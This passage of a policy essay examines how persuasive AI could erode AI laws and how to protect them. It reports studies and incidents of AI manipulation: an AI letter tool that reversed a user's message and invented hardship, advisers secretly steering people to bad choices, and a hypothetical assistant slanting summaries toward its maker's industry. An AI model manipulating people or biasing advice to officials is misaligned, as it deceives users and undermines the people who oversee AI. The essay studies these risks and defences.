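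Patashnik cited research showing that laws passed mainly by one party are more likely to be repealed than laws that received the same total number of votes but from both parties. AI laws still have supporters in both parties, which should help protect them. If a persuader turned AI regulation into a cause that only one party supported, the next change of government would put it at much greater risk, even if overall support stayed the same.

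A law that is legally hard to repeal can still fall once public opinion turns against it. The American ban on alcohol, which began in January 1920, was part of the Constitution, so lifting it required two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In 1930 Morris Sheppard, the senator who had sponsored the ban, compared the chance of repeal to that of a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Repeal came in December 1933. The Depression had made the jobs and taxes from legal alcohol very attractive, and anyone could see that people were still drinking.

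A ban on existing chatbots would have a similar weakness. Opponents of a ban on training larger models would instead have to make voters want something they had never tried. A very good persuader would help them describe future cures and higher incomes.

#### The law goes out of date

A law can lose its effect without being repealed or amended. For example, the RAISE Act has a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would then take 0.5 × 10²⁶ in three years (4 / 2³), and a developer could train an equally dangerous model without the law applying to it. The law would probably still cover the developers of the largest models, but it would miss more and more of the risk.

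This route requires the least from opponents, who need only prevent an update, so anything that makes a new bill likely to fail helps them. The public may also believe the matter is settled because the law still exists. A temporary federal freeze on state laws could cause the same problem by preventing states from revising their rules. Fiefia said of one such proposal that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

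A law passed in response to a disaster may also lose support once calm returns. Patashnik and Zelizer wondered whether the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis would look unnecessary after ten years of rising stock prices. AI rules passed after a frightening accident could look unnecessary after a few calm years, especially if the rules had helped keep those years calm.

### Is persuasive AI needed at all?

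The EU's delay and Colorado's replacement show that ordinary politics, including lobbying by companies, can weaken AI laws. This supports part of the argument about persuasive AI. If opponents can already do this with letters, lawsuits and meetings, even a modest advantage from AI might help them do more.

It also weakens the argument, because persuasive AI isn't responsible for erosion that would have happened without it. If most laws erode because nobody watches the details, a rule that kept AI out of politics would save few of them. AI matters most where ordinary lobbying has fallen short, as it has on preemption, which the industry and the White House have sought for well over a year without getting a statute. A campaign that slowly reduced voters' interest might succeed there, although it would have to overcome the kind of opposition that produced a 99 to 1 vote against preemption.

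### Two older moratoriums

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Public alarm about radioactive fallout, some of which had turned up in milk, helped produce a treaty in 1963 that banned tests everywhere except underground. Once the fallout mostly stopped, much of the protest stopped too, and campaigners lost most of their audience. American underground tests continued for 29 years.

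The next American moratorium, which began in 1992, lasted more than three decades, even though the Senate refused in 1999 to approve a treaty that would have made it permanent. It had several advantages that a halt to AI development would lack. No company depended on selling nuclear tests to the public, weapons laboratories could rely on simulations instead, and seismometers could detect all but the smallest explosions from far away. A limit on AI training would cost some of the world's richest companies much of their expected growth, so its opponents would be much less likely to lose interest.

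In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, in case they created dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them two years later. No accident had occurred, which could have meant either that the precautions were working or that the danger had been small all along. Researchers settled much of this question by putting genes from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria. They found very little risk.

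AI developers can test models for dangerous behavior, but they can't safely release a superintelligent AI to find out what it would do. If a law prevented one from being built, decades could pass without a disaster, and the law's opponents could cite those years as proof that it was never needed.

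## Could persuasion weaken enforcement directly?

A law can remain in force but have little effect, because officials decide how to enforce it. They choose which violations to investigate, how to interpret vague terms, how large a penalty to seek and whether to settle. A legislature can't make all these choices in advance, since no office has enough staff to pursue every violation and no law defines every word. Under Illinois' SB 315, for example, the attorney general could accept two vague paragraphs on how a developer would respond to a safety incident, or insist on a tested procedure.

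Suppose the attorney general's lawyers think they have a 45 percent chance of winning a $1 million penalty from a developer, and the case would take $400,000 of staff time. The expected penalty is $450,000, so the case looks worth bringing. If the developer persuades them that their chance is only 39 percent, the expected penalty falls to $390,000, which is less than the case would cost. A real office would also want to deter other companies, so it wouldn't rely on this calculation alone. But lowering a few lawyers' estimates by 6 percentage points could end the case, and voters might never hear about it.

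Perhaps a few hundred people in the United States make such decisions about AI laws. Talking with 300 of them for 14 minutes each would take 70 hours. They are also much easier to reach than voters because they have to read what companies file with them, whereas voters can ignore a message about AI audits.

Discretion can also strengthen enforcement. State attorneys general have been using older laws on consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising against AI products, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

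### A lawsuit that ended early

An AI letter-writing campaign has also targeted Bonta's office, over a case unrelated to AI law. In July 2026 he and 11 other attorneys general sued to stop the film company Paramount Skydance from buying its rival Warner Bros. Discovery. In August a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians to ask them to write to him. The group warned that the state could lose thousands of jobs because of his opposition, as Paramount's chief executive had reportedly threatened to move the company to Texas, according to The Intercept (2026).

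The group's website used AI to draft the letters. In The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, a documentary producer describes entering one line that thanked Bonta for trying to block the merger. The AI produced a letter in the producer's name that urged Bonta to drop his opposition and recalled a painful search for work, which the producer had never mentioned. The producer only had to press "send". The group's co-founder, Tanner Kelly, later admitted that this "should not have happened", and the group appears to have taken the tool offline, according to The Contrarian's *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* Kelly also said that thousands of real Californians had taken part. A single test can't show how many of their letters misrepresented their views.

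The states settled in September, six months before the trial was due to start. Among other things, Paramount promised to spend at least $1.5 billion more on American film production over five years. Bonta and other prosecutors said they still didn't think the companies should merge, according to Boston 25 News' *States settle lawsuit over Paramount-Warner merger*.

The letters may have made no difference. *Paramount, attorneys general settle lawsuit, clearing a path for Warner Bros. merger* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California's governor, the mayor of Los Angeles and the Democratic candidate for governor all urged Bonta to settle. The governor said he took Paramount's threat to leave the state seriously.

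An opponent of an AI law could use the same approach, since a large AI developer can also threaten to leave a state. The attorney general could still believe in the law but drop a case because the governor thought it would drive away too many jobs. Persuasive AI might help make that argument, but the threat itself would probably matter more than the wording.

### Invented constituents

Officials often use letters and comments to judge what the public wants, so fake ones can mislead them. The largest known case is from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, gives the main sources:

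| Who sent the fake comments | Number | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A campaign funded by the broadband industry | More than 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| A group that investigators could not identify | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per comment. It hired marketing companies, which used the names and addresses of people who had never agreed to take part. It also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

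More of the fake comments opposed the repeal than supported it, but the FCC repealed the rules anyway, which suggests it wasn't simply counting comments. According to internal documents, the industry aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Such cover is most useful to an official who already wants to act. An attorney general reluctant to enforce an AI law could similarly point to thousands of letters from worried small businesses.

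The fake comments in 2017 were easy to spot because few were original. Only 6 percent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. A language model can write a different comment for every name. A Harvard undergraduate showed this in 2019 by using a text-generation program to submit 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal.

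#### More than 20,000 emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region voted on whether to charge fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. It usually gets a handful of comments on a proposal. This time it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees, sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5, so two members changing sides would have reversed the result.

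The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But the board was under other pressure. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court to challenge any penalties on gas appliances. The consultant who ran the email campaign said that nearly 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups had also opposed the proposal.

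It isn't clear how many of the emails were fake, or whether AI wrote any of them. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed their emails and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of fakes could be from about 15 to 95 percent. CiviClick denies having used AI in this campaign.

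Similar complaints have come from the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people denied writing letters that opposed another air-quality rule. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the constituents named on them had not sent them. Both campaigns used companies that offer AI tools, but it is again uncertain whether AI wrote the messages. Sending officials messages in the names of people who did not write them is a problem whether or not AI is involved.

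#### Emails to 7,200 legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, two political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators' offices could tell AI-written letters from human ones. They ran their experiment in 2020 with GPT-3:

1. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes.
2. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write new ones.
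3. They sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.
4. They compared how often each kind of email got a reply, on the assumption that a busy office wouldn't answer a message that was obviously written by a machine.

Overall, the reply rate for the AI-written emails was only about 2 percentage points lower. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. The AI-written emails did slightly better on education, though this could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about 4 points lower.

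A reply doesn't mean that the legislator agreed with the letter or even read it, and Kreps and Kriner didn't measure votes. They also wrote to legislators, who have more reason to care about mail than a prosecutor deciding whether to sue. Today's models would avoid many of GPT-3's mistakes, such as having "Rebecca Johnson" describe herself as a single father, but staff now know that a letter might come from AI.

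That suspicion could also hurt supporters of an AI law. A letter used to be good evidence that somebody cared about an issue, because it took effort to write. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators may have to rely more on polls and town meetings. If officials stop trusting mail, genuine letters in favor of enforcement will count for less too, while lobbyists who can get a meeting will keep their influence. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) sets out to study indirect effects of this kind on political attitudes and behavior.

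#### Too much to read

Large numbers of messages can also weaken enforcement by taking up officials' time, even if the messages convince nobody. In Vacaville, California, AI-generated public records requests have slowed the city's replies to other residents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). State legislators have since passed a bill under which agencies don't have to treat AI messages as if they came from people.

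The extra messages don't have to be malicious. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, says complaints to the federal consumer-finance regulator surged because ordinary people used AI to write them. Many of these may be valid complaints that people would once have found too much trouble to file. If a small office enforcing an AI law received a similar surge, it would still have to sort through the complaints to find the serious ones.

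### Arguments written for officials

A company that wants to weaken enforcement can also argue its case openly to the people in charge. Schneier on Security suggested in 2023 that AI could identify the person with the most influence over a decision, such as an undecided committee member, and write messages aimed at them. In a dispute over an AI law, that person might be the deputy who recommends whether to settle.

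An early demonstration of AI lobbying was unimpressive. A language model read summaries of bills in Congress, judged whether each was relevant to a particular company, and drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. It judged relevance correctly about 75 percent of the time, but always answering "not relevant" would have been correct 71 percent of the time. Current models would do far better, but the demonstration didn't test whether the letters persuaded anyone.

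Officials and judges leave a long public record of speeches and decisions, which an AI could search for arguments they have accepted before. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, personal details such as age and party barely helped AI persuade members of the public. A judge's past rulings are probably a much better guide to what will persuade that judge, but this is a guess.

AI is well suited to persuading regulators through written submissions, because its advantage in experiments came largely from how much it could write. If a developer's safety framework contains 500 checkable claims and each takes 10 minutes to check, one official would need 83 hours, or about two working weeks, to check them all. With AI, the developer could produce a revised version overnight. An official who runs out of time may have to trust unchecked claims because they look thorough.

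#### Judges and juries

Courts limit the length of written arguments, which makes it harder to win by quantity. These limits might reduce AI's advantage, as slower, shorter messages did in the experiments, but a lawyer could still use AI to choose the strongest arguments that fit.

Each side in a lawsuit can also check the other's claims and point out mistakes to the judge, which nobody did for the people in the persuasion experiments. The judge usually explains the decision in writing, and a higher court can review that reasoning.

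Lawyers also have professional duties. A new California law prohibits them from handing core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). This should reduce the number of invented precedents, but it won't stop lawyers from using AI to find the most persuasive way to present true facts, which is part of their job.

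Jurors are the people in a courtroom most like the participants in the persuasion experiments, since they are members of the public who may know little about the subject. But they hear both sides argue for days, mostly in speech, and must discuss the case with one another before deciding. Results from private chats are therefore weak evidence of how well an AI-written argument would persuade a jury.

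These protections are weakest before a case reaches court. When New York's new office reviews a developer's safety framework or summary of catastrophic risks, nobody has the job of arguing against the developer. The research center at Binghamton University could partly fill this role if it reviewed the documents independently. If the office accepts a weak framework, others may never get a chance to challenge it in court.

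### When officials ask AI for help

Officials also use AI for research, summaries and drafting. Legislators' staff use it to summarize bills and prepare for debates, and in January 2026 the US defense secretary announced that models from Google and xAI would operate inside the Pentagon's network. This is a particular problem for an office that enforces AI laws, because the best assistant available may come from a company it regulates.

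People sometimes accept a computer's answer without checking it, which is known as automation bias. Professionals can make this mistake too. As Chen also notes, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund in 2025 for a $440,000 report after AI tools had inserted invented references. In Britain, the decision to ban fans of an Israeli football club from a match cited a previous team visit that an AI tool had made up, and the local police chief left his post over the affair.

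Nobody seems to have intended either mistake, and people found both because anyone can look up a reference or a football match. A bias in emphasis, like the one-sided summary of letters described earlier, would be much harder to notice. If an official asked an assistant whether a developer's late report broke the law, the assistant might describe four reasons for leniency in detail and one reason for a penalty in a single line. The official might close the case and later remember reaching that decision independently.

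Known cases can't show how often officials act on bad AI advice, because they include only the errors that somebody caught. They also don't show that AI has weakened the enforcement of any AI law. An assistant could do that only if its bias consistently favored developers. The tests of whether models favor their own makers found a clear bias in some and very little in others.

AI could also strengthen enforcement. It can compare a new safety framework with last year's in minutes and list the promises that have been removed. A small enforcement office might gain more from this than it loses to an occasional biased summary, if its staff check the important passages.

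### Do experts resist better?

Knowledge probably offers some protection. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Officials also have more reason to be careful than survey volunteers, because a bad decision can damage their careers. The air-quality agency's staff grew suspicious when messages from supposedly different people came from the same email address, and when one message thanked the agency's head for opposing the agency's own rule.

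But an official who is an expert in consumer law can know very little about testing an AI model for dangerous abilities, and may depend more on the developer's explanation than on their own legal training. Kreps and Kriner's results also suggest that handling political mail every day doesn't make people good at recognizing AI-written text.

None of this directly measures how well AI persuades officials. The experiments tested members of the public, and a prosecutor who talked with the same AI may not shift by 13 points. The effect could be smaller because prosecutors hear from skilled advocates all the time, or larger on a technical question about which they had no opinion.

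Politicians have long listened to biased human technical advisers without letting those advisers run the government, which is a reason to doubt that AI would control politicians. A politician can ask a second adviser, talk to people who disagree, and remember which predictions came true.

An AI assistant could influence an official more than a human adviser could, because it would also summarize reports, sort mail and prepare counterarguments. If the official asked it for the case against its own advice, it might give a weak one. The official could ask a colleague instead, but the colleague might be using the same assistant.

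Having several people make a decision would protect less against bad advice if they all used the same AI assistant. Suppose a five-member board is voting on a penalty, and bad advice has a 20 percent chance of misleading each member. If the members get their advice from unrelated sources, the chance that it misleads a majority is about 6 percent. If they all use one assistant, and it misleads either all of them or none, the chance is 20 percent.

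Having several decision-makers doesn't always protect a decision from other kinds of pressure either. During negotiations over the Paramount settlement, the attorneys general of New York and Connecticut made it known that they thought the proposed terms were too weak. Their objections may have improved the final agreement, but all 12 states settled.

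## What could protect AI laws from persuasive AI?

There are two broad ways to protect an AI law. One is to weaken the persuasion by preparing the people who hear it or restricting the companies and campaigns that use it. The other is to make the law harder to undo even when the persuasion works. Researchers have tested the first approach in experiments, while the evidence for the second comes mostly from the history of other laws.

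### Warnings and labels

A few sentences of warning can make a chatbot much less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. People rated their views on a political subject, talked with a chatbot instructed to change those views, and rated them again. Some had first read that chatbots can have motives other than informing people, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue.

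In the first experiment, researchers used GPT-4.1 to argue about housing policy and measured, among other things, which of two groups people wanted to receive $100. In the second, they used Grok 4.5 to argue about one of 15 political questions, and some people also learned which side it would take. Across both, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 60 percent). They didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI in general.

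Naming the chatbot's side in the warning made no detectable difference, so a chatbot company could show everyone the same warning without knowing what its customers had told the chatbot to do.

The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the average reduction was only about 2 points. But the 48 percent figure may understate the protection. The chatbots mostly argued against people's starting views, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time even if nobody tries to persuade them. A warning can't prevent that part of the change.

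Telling people only that a text comes from AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI wrote the message, told others that a human expert wrote it, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages shifted support by 9.7 points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, even though 92 percent of the people who saw a label believed it.

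The word "expert" may have made up for any distrust of AI, and the results reflect how Americans saw AI in 2024. Earlier studies of labels had mixed results, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people's ratings of a political message are a poor predictor of how much it changes their views, as Gallegos and colleagues point out.

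In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a campaign's chatbot about issues on which AI had previously been especially persuasive. The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The shift fell to 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue and an order to hide its goal.

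The label probably failed because people already knew they had been talking with AI. At least 98 percent of each group did, including the group that saw no label. The fuller disclosure told people that somebody was trying to change their minds. Even with that disclosure, the chatbot was about as persuasive as the professional canvassers in the 2026 experiments, although the two studies used different issues and measurements.

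Warnings barely restrict free speech, because everyone can still make their case. But they may weaken good arguments as well as bad ones, including arguments for an AI law. Weakening both sides equally would still help a popular law, because its opponents have more people to win over. In the earlier example of an audit law with 70 percent support, two equally persuasive AIs reduced support to 60.4 percent. If warnings halved both conversion rates, from 48 to 24 percent, support would be 70 − 35 × 0.24 + 15 × 0.24 = 65.2 percent.

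A secret campaign won't carry a warning, so a chatbot company, a school or a government would have to warn people beforehand. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that disclosures may lose their effect as people get used to them.

Longer lessons might last better, but fewer people would take them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial in which people play a language model in training, choosing answers and watching their scores change. The experiment had 274 participants, and the control group watched a video on the history of AI instead. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without a good reason, or promoted a particular hotel. People who had done the tutorial had 42 percent lower odds of giving in than the control group. If half of an untrained group gave in, about 37 percent of a trained group would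 (0.58 / 1.58). The result was barely significant (p = 0.045), and none of the scenarios was political.

### A second AI that watches the first

An AI could also warn people about manipulation during a conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to consult an AI adviser on decisions such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. Some advisers secretly tried to steer people toward a bad choice. For half the participants, a second AI, the "warden", read the conversation and sent them private warnings when it suspected manipulation.

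Manipulative advisers succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without the warden and 30.4 percent of the time with it. The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator, which suggests that people might not need the most advanced AI to protect themselves. But the warden also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to follow honest advice. In the hiring task, it too often misclassified a fair discussion of two candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation.

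That mistake would be a serious problem in politics, where a fair answer about a bill usually has to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. The tasks in the experiment also had a better and a worse answer, so the researchers could tell when a warning was wrong. There is often no agreed way to do that for an opinion about an AI law.

The warden issued warnings but did not argue the other side, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI arguing for a law would cancel the effect of one arguing against it. The warden would also need to come from someone other than the chatbot's maker, since a company that biased its chatbot could bias the warden too.

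### What developers have promised

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in different directions on persuasion.

| Framework | Treatment of persuasion |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2023 | A tracked risk, with levels up to "critical" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No longer tracked |
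| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A recognized risk called "harmful manipulation", with no levels |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A new critical level for harmful manipulation |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | The same critical level, with no earlier warning level |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical weapons, but no longer persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion was also missing from OpenAI's list of less developed risks that it is still researching. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called dropping persuasion a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told the magazine that the decision was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than helping someone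 build a weapon.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's rules. The framework's definition of harmful manipulation includes "coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes", which could cover a covert AI campaign against an AI law. But the framework has no levels of danger for manipulation, though it has three for each of the other risks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

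Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). To test for this, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns people to an AI explicitly told to steer them, an AI not explicitly told to, or no AI. It measures how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. The second measurement could help detect an assistant that argues against regulation without being asked.

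Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can release a model that reaches the threshold if it judges that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. In making that judgment, it considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. The company requires this judgment only before it releases a model to outsiders, so it could use a highly persuasive model to write its own lobbying material without first making it. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability.

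#### Neutral chatbots

OpenAI restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, but these restrictions don't cover what a chatbot tells a user who asks about an AI law. Developers therefore also need a standard for political neutrality.

Neutrality is hard to define. A chatbot that gives both sides equal space makes a weak case look as good as a strong one, but if it favors the stronger case, somebody has to decide which case is stronger. *Risks from AI persuasion* raises the concern that even careful efforts to make AI truthful could lock in people's existing biases and assumptions.

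The deliberative polls described earlier offer a way around this, because people can agree on a fair process without agreeing on the answer. Hewitt and colleagues propose comparing how each new model changes users' opinions with how opinions change in such polls. They don't want developers to train models to match the polls, because a model could produce the same shifts in opinion by very different means. Using this method for AI laws would first require a deliberative poll on safety audits and limits on training.

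### What governments can restrict

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

An argument based on facts could easily fall outside this ban. An AI that gives a voter 37 checkable claims about safety audits is not using a hidden technique, and the voter may end up better informed. Changing someone's mind about a law is also difficult to call significant harm. A campaign that lied or concealed its purpose would be closer to what the Act prohibits, but a regulator would still have to prove the harm.

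The EU could widen the ban to cover any AI that argues very effectively, but that would restrict ordinary political speech, including speech in favor of AI laws. In the United States, the First Amendment would make such a ban even harder to defend. American courts have been more willing to accept rules that require political advertisers to disclose who paid for their ads.

The EU's main disclosure duty for chatbots, in Article 50 of the Act, began to apply on August 2, 2026. It requires providers to make sure people know they are talking with an AI, but this kind of disclosure had no effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsor. A campaign's chatbot would then have to reveal its purpose and instructions.

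Requiring fuller disclosure would restrict speech much less than a ban, and the experiment suggests it could halve the effect. But campaigns would have a strong reason to cheat, because the fuller disclosure also made people more critical of the campaign's methods and more willing to punish it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want the disclosures to be legally binding and open to audits.

American states have focused on deceptive election material, and between 2019 and 2025, 26 of them passed laws that ban such AI content or require a label on it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) looked for AI-generated text and images in the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates. It found that AI use increased significantly between 2023 and 2025 and was often undisclosed. Candidates in states with these laws used about as much AI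 as candidates elsewhere, with at most a modest difference in federal races.

This shows how little of a campaign's AI use the laws cover, but it doesn't prove that they failed, since they mostly allow AI content that isn't deceptive. Most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, whereas a legislature can vote on an AI bill at any time of year. Election boards also often lack the technical skill to find violations.

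Any restriction on AI persuasion is itself an AI law, so its opponents could use persuasive AI to weaken it. Passing the restriction before the technology improves much further would give them less time to do so.

### Making a law harder to undo

Lawmakers could instead accept that some persuasion will succeed and design the law to survive it.

| Design | How it helps | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
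| Early passage | Opponents need a majority for repeal, when they could have blocked a bill at any stage | Lawmakers know less about the technology |
| Independent regulator | A new government can't immediately change how officials enforce the law | Voters have less control, and AI can still persuade the regulator |
| Fixed funding | Legislators can't starve the regulator by neglecting it in a budget | A later majority can change the formula |
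| Supermajority for repeal | A narrow shift in opinion isn't enough | It can block improvements too |
| Treaty | Leaving takes time and angers other countries | It may collapse if one major country leaves |
| Physical control of chips | A government that changes its mind can't act on it quickly | It is expensive and requires intrusive inspections |

Independence and fixed funding have protected regulators only partly. Fixed funding can protect a regulator from neglect, but a government that wants to weaken the regulator can still do so in other ways. Congress designed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to be independent, and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that it wouldn't depend on yearly budgets. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss its director at will. In February 2025 a new administration told the bureau's staff to stop most of their work, and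 in July Congress cut the maximum funding it could receive by nearly half.

A supermajority rule protects a law only if an ordinary majority can't change the rule. If Congress passed a law that required a two-thirds vote for its own repeal, a later Congress could repeal that requirement by a simple majority. The rule would have to be in a constitution or in a measure passed directly by voters. Even a constitutional rule can be repealed, as the US ban on alcohol was.

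In 2020, California's voters passed a privacy law that legislators can amend by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose. An AI law with the same rule would be easier to strengthen than to weaken, and legislators could still update a computing threshold as models became more efficient. But courts would have to decide which amendments furthered the purpose, and a skilled lawyer can present almost any exemption as an improvement.

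### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty combines several of these protections. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. Its main measures are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in New York's RAISE Act.
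- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, have to be in monitored facilities.
- Governments restrict research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

The draft is designed to let people keep using today's AI, so the models that beat expert debaters could remain in use for as long as the agreement lasts. Inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Running an existing model all day to persuade voters to support leaving the agreement would be permitted.

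Developers might also be able to make existing models more persuasive. A common estimate of the computing that training takes is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the smaller Llama in the 2025 study, on the 56,283 conversations from that study. If each conversation has 3,000 tokens, this takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.7 × 10⁸) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is more than a thousand times below the level at which monitoring begins.

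The agreement could cover such training if it also counted the computing used to train the original model, or if it listed persuasion as a restricted research topic. Either change would require inspectors to monitor much smaller projects. Governments could also limit how people use existing models, but Scher and colleagues warn that such controls would be more invasive than controls on training.

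Even a small increase in political pressure could matter over decades. As an invented example, suppose the agreement ends if either the United States or China leaves, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaving each year. The chance that it lasts 20 years is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent. If persuasive AI raised the yearly risk to 3 percent for each country, that chance would fall to 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30 percent. Persuasion could therefore shorten the agreement's life considerably without turning most people against it.

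A country that left could resume development quickly, because the draft leaves the chips in place for existing applications. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments shut down the existing chips and the factories that supply them. That delay would give a persuaded country time to reconsider and other countries time to respond. But the shutdown would also deprive everyone of the AI services that the draft tries to preserve, so fewer people would support an agreement that required it.

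The draft's verification measures would also limit civil liberties. Governments would monitor training, track the relatively few researchers with the necessary skills, and restrict what those researchers could study. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater danger to freedom. As safeguards, they propose narrow powers, transparency and shared international control.

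### What if the law is wrong?

The main objection to these protections is that they would also make it harder to change a law for good reasons. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that one generation had no right to bind the next, and an AI law could easily need correction within a few years. For example, officials began to relax the American rules on recombinant DNA after only two years. If that had required a two-thirds vote of Congress, laboratories might have followed unnecessary restrictions for decades.

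Persuasive AI strengthens this objection in one respect. The conversations in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment moved people in roughly the same direction as informed discussion did. If AI helps citizens understand a law and they then decide it is bad, protecting the law from their opinion is hard to justify in a democracy.

Supporters of protecting AI laws can reply that protections don't have to treat all persuasion alike. The warden reduced the success of manipulative advisers by 35 percentage points and that of honest ones by 8.6, so it could tell them apart to some extent. Disclosure rules likewise allow every argument and only stop campaigns from hiding what they are doing. This reply works well for measures aimed at the persuaders, but not for a supermajority rule, which makes a law equally hard to change whether the reasons for changing it are good or bad.

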